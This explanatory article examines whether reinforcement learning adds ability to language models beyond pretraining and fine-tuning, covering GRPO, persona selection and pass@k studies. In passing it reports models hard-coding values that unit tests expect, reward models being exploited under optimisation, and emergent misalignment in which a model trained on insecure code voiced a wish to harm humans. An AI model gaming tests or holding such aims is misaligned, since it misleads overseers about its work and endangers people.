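# When reinforcement learning improves a language model beyond pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

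## What pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each teach a model

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train the model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and the result is called a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this next-token training on a far smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

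On a common view of how these stages divide the work, pretraining gives the model its knowledge and the later stages only select how the model uses it: which persona it imitates (a kind of writer, with a character and a competence of its own), how much expertise it shows, how reliably it behaves well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, calls a version of this the elicitation theory. Lambert also expects the theory to hold only for light training recipes, now that RL takes a growing share of the compute behind leading models. Anyone deciding whether to pay for an RL run has a stake in that question, and the mechanics of training settle more of it than one might expect. A single piece of arithmetic is enough to show them: what is 17 × 24? (It is 408.)

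### Predicting the next token

Write $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$ after the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

Suppose a web page contains "17 × 24 = 408", and the model gives "408" (treated here as one token) a probability of 2%. The loss at that position is −ln 0.02, about 3.9. If training raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to about 0.7. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so a page with "17 × 24 = 398" trains the model towards 398 just as strongly. The model learns the right answer only because right answers, and the methods that lead to them, are common enough in the text.

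A base model may well have learned the times tables and long multiplication, but it has also learned what worksheets look like, so it may follow "What is 17 × 24?" with "What is 18 × 24?" instead of answering. In Lambert's similar example, a base model asked for the capital of France might produce questions about Germany and Italy.

SFT deals with this by showing the model answers. A developer pairs the prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, say "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408", and minimises

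$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, because an example answer is also text in which every position has a known next token. The data and some settings change. Lambert explains that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. Developers also use a lower learning rate. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak rate went from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. The amount of data has ranged from about 10,000 examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 to about a million for the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 in 2024.

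Much of what the model learns during SFT is format, such as answering the question and then stopping. The loss also pushes the model towards any fact or method in the example answers that the base model lacks.

### Learning from a score

In RL nobody supplies the answer. The model samples one, and a checker returns a reward $r(x,y)$, which is 1 if the final answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the goal as maximising the expected reward. For one question with a right-or-wrong check, that is just the model's chance of getting it right:

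$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The checker is an ordinary program, and there is no useful way to differentiate its verdict. The probabilities in front of it are another matter. The reward does not depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This sum runs over every possible answer, which is hopeless to compute. The chain rule helps, since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$ and therefore $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting gives

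$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

That is the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL term for the model being trained). It is an average over the model's own answers, so it can be estimated from a few samples. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the update nudges each token's probability up or down. Lambert derives the general case, in which an environment responds between the model's actions. The environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$ either.

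SFT's gradient contains the same $\nabla \log \pi$. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes both methods as one formula with a coefficient on each token's gradient. The coefficient is always 1 in SFT and depends on the reward in RL. The methods also differ in who writes the answers, which in RL is the model itself. With a plain 0-or-1 reward, the policy gradient is the SFT gradient on the model's own correct answers, and the wrong ones contribute nothing.

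The gradient estimate contains no term for an answer the model did not sample, which matters for almost every dispute about RL. If no rollout (one complete attempt, from prompt to final answer) reaches 408, the estimate includes no reward for reaching it.

### Baselines, and a group of eight

Estimates from a few samples are noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, a number that does not depend on the particular answer, from every reward. This leaves the expected gradient alone, because

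$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. It does change what each sample contributes. With $b = 0.25$, a right answer counts +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, so training now also pushes the model away from wrong answers. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

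An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, often about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, takes the group's average reward as the baseline, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

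Say the model answers our question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so if an answer reaches 408 through two errors that cancel, the tokens in those errors also receive +1.73.

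*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) takes up exactly this weakness. With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a right answer is the square root of (number wrong / number right), so the rarer the success, the harder GRPO pushes towards it, including when it was luck. For groups of eight the formula gives:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total push (sum of absolute advantages) |
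| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none to score | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score | 0 |

The total is largest when the group splits evenly. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the gradient from one question cannot exceed a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards. This bound is also highest when half the answers are right and half are wrong. It suggests drawing more samples for questions near that split, although it doesn't measure how much the model learns from them.

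Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. A variant named Dr. GRPO omits the division, so correct answers in our group count +0.75 and incorrect ones −0.25. According to Lambert, this also puts less weight on a hard question with a single success, which may be the one worth learning from. Full GRPO also limits how much the model changes. It clips large changes in token probabilities, and it can penalise drift from a reference copy of the model (the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions). Many recent runs turn that penalty off.

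The first training run with GRPO sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions. *DeepSeekMath* reports that its 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. These scores are now out of date, but papers from 2026 still start from the algorithm.

### When all eight get the same score

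If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0 and the standard deviation is also 0, so the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard implementations and sets the advantage to zero, which leaves no gradient from the reward. The same happens when all eight answers are right. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such questions "zero-variance prompts".

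More is lost when all eight answers are wrong than when all eight are right, since a model that gets them all right had little left to learn from the problem. One failed rollout may have computed 340 and 68 correctly and then added them to get 398, while another drifted into writing more worksheet questions, yet both score 0. *TRCA* (2026), which proposes extra rewards for intermediate steps, points out that failed rollouts can differ in quality along the way and that the final outcome alone cannot rank them.

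If the model is right with probability $p$ on each try, all eight tries fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is about 10% at $p$ = 25% and 92% at $p$ = 1%. At $p$ = 95%, all eight are right in about two groups out of three. *EP-GRPO* (2026) similarly describes uniform groups as a problem early in training and on very hard tasks, and again late in training, once the model has mastered its questions. One remedy it lists, DAPO's "dynamic sampling", detects such groups and samples again, which can help only if the model sometimes produces a right answer.

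*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two GRPO variants and found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of questions with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. The paper presents this as support for its hypothesis that all-wrong questions hurt training. That may be true, but a weaker checkpoint would fail more questions either way, so the correlation does not show that these questions cause the weaker performance.

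This also explains why RL on language models needed good pretraining first, since pretraining makes $p$ greater than zero. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling RL at Anthropic, recalled that the learning curves of older RL agents stayed flat for a long time while the agents learned the basics of their world. Language models mostly skip that phase, he said, because they can already do some of the basic tasks.

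### Human preferences and automatic checks

The policy gradient works with any score. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Developers fit the reward model so that the probability of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the reward model's scores. RL then maximises that score. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that dates from the Tülu 3 work of 2024, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches a reference answer or the code passes its unit tests.

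The choice of reward determines what training pushes the model towards. If a reward model scores the eight wrong answers to 17 × 24, the scores will almost certainly differ slightly, and GRPO will have a gradient again. But that gradient will push the model towards the wrong answers that score highest, perhaps the ones that are best laid out. Lambert treats the learned score as at best a proxy that hard optimisation tends to exploit, which is a main reason for the KL penalty. Douglas made a similar complaint that the people whose judgements the reward model learns from are poor at telling which answer is better and lean towards longer ones.

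Checking the answer directly removes those errors but allows others. Douglas mentioned models that find out what a unit test expects and hard-code the value. Such checks are also available for arithmetic and code but not for essay quality, which has to be assessed by learned or human judgement.

### A signal per token or per rollout

Trenton Bricken, Douglas's colleague and fellow guest, contrasted pretraining and RL by how often the model gets feedback. The next-token loss gives dense feedback. A thirty-token answer contains thirty targets, and at each one the loss measures how much probability the model gave to the right token. The model can learn from a target even if it gave the right token a probability of only 1%.

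RLVR gives a single yes-or-no reward after the thirtieth token, which carries at most one bit of information, and GRPO applies that reward to all thirty tokens. An answer thousands of tokens long would also get only one reward. The reward doesn't show where the addition went wrong, but over many rollouts, tokens that tend to lead to 408 become more likely.

The dense signal has a drawback, because it also penalizes correct solutions that differ from the example. The example answer above starts from 17 × 20. If a model were inclined to compute 24 × 10 + 24 × 7 = 240 + 168 instead, it would also reach 408, but SFT would push it away from that route at almost every token. The reward accepts both routes. Scoring each reasoning step is a middle ground. *DeepSeekMath* got better results this way than from scoring only the end, in a small experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the method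 requires a scorer that can judge steps.

### What is the model missing?

Suppose, finally, that a model gets 17 × 24 wrong and its owner wonders whether RL would help. That depends on why it fails.

The model may lack the knowledge a task requires. If it has no method for multiplying two-digit numbers, sampling will produce the right answer only by accident, and RL will have almost nothing to reinforce. Adding worked examples to the training data can teach the method, but a checker can't supply it. Douglas argued that nothing in the structure of RL prevents it from adding new knowledge, given enough compute and a clean signal, and cited DeepMind's Go and chess programs. But he also said that one side always wins in those games, so there is always a reward to learn from. A model learning multiplication may get no reward, because all its answers can be wrong.

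In other cases, the model has the knowledge but lacks a behaviour. It knows how to multiply, but it continues the worksheet instead of answering, or gives a number with no working. A better prompt or a few demonstrations may be enough to fix this. Douglas similarly explained reports of models improving after RL on a single example by saying that the example gets the model to backtrack and format its answer properly, which lets it use what it learned in pretraining.

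The remaining case is a model that has both but uses them unreliably, like the one that got two out of eight. Here RL has right and wrong answers to compare from the first step. Yue and colleagues found signs that low accuracy can hide this kind of ability. They read a base model's correct answers to 25 GSM8K questions that it solved less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of the questions, at least one answer used sound reasoning. Their models date from 2024 and the questions are easy by current standards, so this shows that the case exists but not how common it is today.

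A single wrong answer doesn't show which of these explanations is true. Eight wrong answers are not much better, since a model with a 1% success rate gets all eight wrong about nine times out of ten. Telling the explanations apart requires either many more attempts, usually measured by pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k tries), or a different prompt, which takes much less compute to try.

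## Checking whether the behaviour is already there: personas and levels of expertise

A base model that fails with one prompt can succeed with another because it has no single level of skill. It is trained to predict textbook solutions, confidently wrong forum answers, and worksheets with no answers, and the prompt largely determines which kind of text it produces.

### A mixture of writers

Suppose the training text comes from several personas, and persona $k$ would answer question $x$ with $y$ with probability $\pi_k(y \mid x)$. The model's output is then a mixture:

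$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, \pi_k(y \mid x), \qquad \sum_k w_k(x) = 1.$$

The weight $w_k(x)$ is the probability, given the prompt $x$, that the text comes from persona $k$. This mixture describes the model's outputs, and the network need not contain a separate part for each persona. If persona $k$ is right with probability $a_k$, the model's accuracy is $\sum_k w_k a_k$.

Suppose a model mixes two personas, an expert with 80% accuracy and a novice with 20% accuracy. Novices write more of the web, so the expert has a weight of 0.1 and the novice 0.9. The model's accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. Raising the expert's weight to 0.9 increases accuracy to 74%. Putting all the weight on the expert gives 80%, which is the maximum because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

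So the claim that later training "only selects" means that training changes the weights $w_k$ but not the personas $\pi_k$.

A prompt is evidence about who is writing, so it changes the weights on the expert and the novice. Suppose half of the expert's answers open by splitting the problem into parts, but only 5% of the novice's do. If someone starts the model's answer with that opening, the expert's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 0.53. Accuracy doubles to about 52%, assuming the opening is evidence only about who is writing.

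RL can change the weights through the reward. Imagine rounds of training in which the model answers many questions and then learns from its correct answers only. In the first round, 8 of the 26 points of accuracy come from the expert, so the expert wrote 31% of the correct answers. If training moves only the weights, 0.31 becomes the expert's new weight. Each round multiplies the odds on the expert by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4:

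| Rounds of training | Expert's weight | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 78% |

This looks a lot like a successful RL run, including the flattening at the end, even though the model has learned no new mathematics. But the policy gradient can also change the personas themselves, not just how often the model uses each one. It raises the probability of whatever tokens led to reward, including tokens that would make the expert persona more accurate. The 80% ceiling assumes that RL only selects among existing personas, and only experiments can show how closely real training matches that assumption.

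### Skill as an input: chess

Chess is convenient for this check because players have numerical ratings (Elo, where higher is stronger). *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a chess model trained to match human moves at a given level, including mistakes. Maia-2 takes a position and a rating category for each player, using 11 categories that range from below 1100 to 2000 or above. The experimenters change the category while keeping the position and the model's parameters fixed, so any change in the predicted move is due to the stated skill level.

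*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) builds something closer to a dial. Its model, Allie, learns one vector for weak play and one for strong play, and represents a player with rating $k$ as a blend:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}.$$

A 500-rated player is all weak vector, a 3000-rated player all strong, and a 1500-rated player 60% weak.

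Web text rarely states how skilled its writer is, so a language model has to infer skill from the text itself. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) found signs of this in a model that predicts the next character of a chess game record. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, was significantly better at telling players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 when trained on this model than when trained on a randomly initialised one. The paper hypothesised that the model's estimate of skill influences which move it picks.

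A cue can also fail. Changing the rating in ChessGPT-Base's prompt barely changed the quality of its moves, and *ChessGPT* (2023) suggests that the model may have learned an average policy instead of one for each skill level. The training data covered a wide range of ratings, so including many skill levels in the data doesn't guarantee that a label will bring out the right one.

### Character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the broader claim that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its text, and that later training refines one persona, called the Assistant. The paper therefore predicts that training on answer $y$ to prompt $x$ should make the Assistant more like a character who would say $y$.

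Their best-known evidence is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code for simple coding tasks, and the model began expressing a wish to harm humans. This broad change does not appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the answers are the same. Insecure code is evidence of malice mainly when the programmer wasn't asked to write it.

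The evidence from inside the network fits too. Lambert describes how Chen and colleagues (2025) extract a "persona vector". They have a model respond under system prompts that encourage a trait, such as sycophancy, and under prompts that suppress it. They average the activations at one layer for each set of responses and subtract:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{no trait}}.$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations during generation strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues point out that the same vectors mediate changes caused by both prompts and training, as one would expect if both act on the same weights. Lu and colleagues collected vectors for more than 275 character types. In several models, the main direction of variation ran from bards and tricksters to engineers, analysts and the default Assistant. Marks and colleagues add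 that the same direction exists in the corresponding base models, before any assistant training.

The model can also still imitate the other writers. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a notebook file, much as a base model might.

All this is good evidence that later training selects a character, but much weaker evidence about expertise, because a model can become less sycophantic without solving any more problems than before. Marks and colleagues discuss a stricter view, which they judge somewhat too strong, that fine-tuning is simply conditioning, with each training example counting as evidence about the writer, as in the mixture formula. They cite mixed results on whether later training adds capabilities. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that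 were uncommon in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch.

### How much does later training have to add?

If the ability is already there, a little information should be enough to bring it out. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. *LIMA* tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RL. On 300 test prompts, people judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. These models are now obsolete.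 The comparison also measured which answers people preferred, and a well-organised answer can win without requiring any skill that is hard to learn.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) checked how a Llama 2 base model ranked each token in the chat model's answers. That token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank".

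This result is less decisive than it sounds. At each position, the base model was continuing a good answer that the chat model had written up to that point. A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal, since one early token may determine whether a solution takes the right approach.

Their other experiment avoids both problems because the base model writes the whole answer. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored answers to 1,000 instructions on a scale up to 5. Llama-2-70b averaged 3.33 with a bare question template. The same base model averaged 4.74 when given a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, containing a general instruction and three example answers in the style of a good assistant. The version trained with SFT and RLHF averaged 4.67. Safer answers account for much of the base model's improvement, but its score for factual accuracy also rose from 3.78 to 4.65. Lin and colleagues cautioned that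 coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need training.

Critics focused on mathematics. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that style and format stop improving much after about 100 fine-tuning examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more examples, roughly following a power law. It is hard to see why more examples would keep helping if they only showed the model which writer to imitate.

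Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply by making the hypothesis quantitative. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they define the complexity given a model with parameters $\theta$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}.$$

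The program may contain a prompt, training data or new parameters, all of which count towards its length. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many otherwise complex tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available. The definition includes a target score, so the critics' finding no longer refutes the hypothesis. A short program may be enough to reach 70%, even if reaching 80% takes a long one.

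On GSM8K, the grade-school problems from the previous section, none of their three base models scored above 29.6% with an empty prompt, but a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) took Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that. The results for the smaller SmolLM3 support the hypothesis less well. Their best score with its base model was 58.4%, and performance levelled off only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. The fully trained version reached 82.8%.

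That 24-point gap might be ability that later training added, or it might reflect a poor search, because the method can show that a short program exists but can't rule one out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the later training included GSM8K's training data. The program's length also doesn't account for the effort of finding it, so a short program isn't necessarily easy for a developer to find.

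### Trying prompts before paying for training

The practical test is to measure how well the base model performs without changing its parameters. This requires a few hundred questions and a way to check the answers. The questions are split into one set for choosing prompts and another for reporting the result, because the best score among twenty prompts on a small set will be partly due to luck.

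The first prompt to try is a plain template that marks where the question ends and the answer begins. Reading a few dozen failures at this stage helps, because an output that continues the prompt as if it were a worksheet and one that gets a multiplication wrong both score zero but need different fixes.

The tester can next add cues about the writer. A line can present the text as a worked solution from a mathematics textbook. Two or three complete examples can show competent working and a clearly marked final answer. The tester can also write the first words of the answer, such as "Split 24 into 20 and 4", and let the model continue. Lin and colleagues found that when the answer began "Thank you for asking! The", Llama-2-7b could fluently answer a question it otherwise tended to mishandle. Those words contain no information about the subject, so the rest of the answer came from pretraining.

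A weak prompt can hide an ability. Suppose that, given a bare question, the base model puts 90% of its probability on imitating writers who never answer, and the rest on writers who are right 80% of the time. Its measured accuracy is then 8%. An RL run that teaches the model to answer every time could raise accuracy to 80%, and anyone who had tested only the bare question would mistake the 72-point gain for an improvement in mathematical ability. A fair comparison uses the best prompt for the base model and a good prompt for the trained model.

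A successful prompt does not always show that the behaviour was already there, because worked examples can teach a method as well as indicate which kind of writer to imitate. If the examples explain long multiplication, the model may have learned it from the prompt. This is less likely if the examples come from a different kind of problem, or if the prompt is only a few neutral opening words. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure helps because the length of the program limits how much information it can add.

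A prompt that fails to produce the behaviour is less informative than one that succeeds, because an effective prompt may exist that nobody has found. Or, as with ChessGPT, the model may have learned how players of different strengths play without linking that knowledge to the label in the prompt. Allowing more attempts per question, which the next section covers, can sometimes reveal an ability that no prompt brought out reliably.

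Training may still be worthwhile even if a prompt fully produces the behaviour. A long prompt uses context on every call, although developers can cache most of the computation, and Lambert reports that fine-tuning a personality into a model is more robust than prompting for it. A prompt found during the test can also improve the RL run. If it raises accuracy from 1% to 25%, far fewer groups of eight sampled answers will lack a correct one, so RL has correct answers to reinforce from the start.

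### Beating every writer in the training data

The mixture formula seems to imply that a model can never outperform the best writer it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence* for a model that samples from an equal mixture of experts. They also show that lowering the temperature can let a model exceed this limit. Temperature controls how random sampling is, and near zero the model almost always picks its most probable option.

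The example from the start of the section shows why this works. The model is right 26% of the time. Suppose that on every question the other 74% is spread evenly over ten different wrong answers, at 7.4% each. The right answer is then always the most probable one, so a model that always picks the most probable answer scores 100%, well above the expert's 80%. Picking this way amounts to a vote among the personas, which removes errors that differ between writers but reinforces errors they share. If most novices make the same mistake, and that mistake has a probability of 50%, the model picks it every time and accuracy falls to zero.

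Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50-million-parameter models trained only on games by players below a maximum rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Its data had the least variety of moves in common positions, which fits the theory. A 1000-rated player may be roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, but the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions where avoiding a blunder mattered a lot.

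A model can also get past the ceiling without voting. If one persona is reliable on algebra and very poor at geometry, and another is the reverse, a model that picks the right persona for each question will beat both. Selection is limited by how well the best persona does on each question, which can be much higher than any single persona's average.

The objection refutes the claim that a model can be no better than its best writer, but it doesn't show that RL is needed, because these models got their extra strength from next-token training and a sampling setting. Zhang and colleagues say they found the removal of errors and no evidence of new abstract reasoning. RL may only make a model choose its most common answer, which a few lines of code could also do. An RL run should therefore also be compared with the base model sampled at a low temperature and, for answers that take many tokens to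 reach, with a majority vote over several complete attempts, since picking the likeliest token at each step may not produce the likeliest final answer.

### Reasoning that no writer would produce

A more basic objection is that nothing in RL keeps the model within the personas. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, so if a strange abbreviation or an unreadable detour makes right answers more likely, the policy gradient will reinforce it. A little RL may make the model write like a more careful human, but after a lot of RL its reasoning may match nobody in the training data, and a change in the weights on the personas $\pi_k$ could not explain that. Marks and colleagues accept that RL can go beyond imitation, since chess and Go programs have built superhuman skill through RL with no human games to imitate.

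They reply that a language model starts from a different place, because simulating a competent, helpful person is already a good way to earn most of the rewards that developers offer, and training tends to reuse mechanisms that work before it builds new ones. They also report that the persona account did not seem to predict assistants' behaviour any less well during 2025, when RL and other later training grew substantially. This is an informal impression from people who develop such models. They expect the argument that later training mainly elicits existing abilities to weaken as training grows. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same position, also lists whether longer and more intensive training will make AIs less persona-like as an open question.

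The reply is more convincing for character than for skill. A model can remain the same polite assistant while solving equations in a way that no textbook author would. Marks and colleagues themselves leave open whether a model's written reasoning is the Assistant character's thoughts or just computation that helps produce the character's lines. If it is just computation, RL could radically change the reasoning without visibly changing the persona, and detecting the change would require examining which problems the model can solve and the steps it takes.

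## Measuring whether reinforcement learning added ability or reliability

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on the fortieth try. If each attempt is independent and right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over its problems. At $k=1$ it is ordinary accuracy. At large $k$ it measures coverage, the share of problems the model solves at least once within $k$ attempts. This gives a way to test the claim that RL only selects. A run that only makes the model more consistent should raise the score at small $k$ and do little for it at large $k$. A run that adds ability should raise it at large $k$ too.

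On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems, a base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves each of 70 problems in 60% of attempts and never solves the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 68.2% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| 24 | 70.8% | 70.0% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 70.0% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 70.0% |

The RL model is better for someone who wants one answer per question, while the base model is better for someone who can run 64 attempts and check them all. You can't tell this from the base model's 5% accuracy, because a model that always solves five problems and never solves the other 95 has the same accuracy, and its pass@256 is still 5%.

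### Estimating the curve

Nobody knows $p$, so an experimenter samples $n$ attempts at each problem (with $n \ge k$), counts the correct ones, $c$, and computes

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. Attempts picked this way are $k$ independent attempts, so the fraction averages $(1-p)^k$ and the estimator is unbiased. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) proposed it and warned against using the measured accuracy $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$, which gives an estimate that is too low on average. With two right answers in eight attempts and $k=4$, that substitution gives 68%, while the estimator gives 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

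Binomial coefficients become enormous at $n$ = 1,024, so it is easier to compute the equivalent product in *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022):

$$1-\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right),$$

or simply 1 if there are fewer than $k$ wrong answers.

When $k=n$, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The right-hand end of a curve, which is the part people argue about, is therefore the noisiest.

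A fair comparison uses problems outside the training set, an automatic checker, and the same number of attempts and length limit for both models. Each model should get a temperature that suits it, as with prompts. The experimenter should record the count $c$ for every problem as well as the averages, and should ideally sample the base model twice. A problem that a model solves once in 1,024 attempts on average has a 37% chance of going unsolved in a fresh batch of 1,024, so some problems will switch between solved and unsolved even without any training.

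### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues ran this comparison across many models in April 2025 and revised their paper that November. The scores are now out of date, but much of the later debate starts from them.

| Task | Starting models | RL-trained versions | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleRLZoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
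| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

In the mathematics experiments, RL started from models that had only been pretrained. The SimpleRLZoo models trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and received a reward only for correct answers. In the programming and visual reasoning experiments, the starting models had already had some training after pretraining, so "base model" there means the model before RL.

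Both models in each pair got the same plain prompt, without worked examples. That probably handicapped the base models, which makes the results below more striking.

At $k=1$ the RL models were ahead, but the base models overtook them in all three kinds of task as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32B base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Yue and colleagues' strongest RL models led by nearly 30 points at $k=1$, and their base models still overtook them at larger $k$.

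The counts for individual problems are consistent with this. RL left more problems with accuracy near 100% and fewer with accuracy around 10% or 20%, but it also left more at zero. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a listed range of LiveCodeBench problems, the programming model solved 23 before RL and 20 after, including only one that it had not solved before.

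They also followed a single GRPO run, which trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-level problems. On 821 held-out problems from the same source, it scored:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the first 150 steps, accuracy rose 15 points and coverage fell by less than one point. Over the next 300, accuracy rose another 3 points while coverage fell by more than 4. Stopping this run early would have been better for someone who needs coverage.

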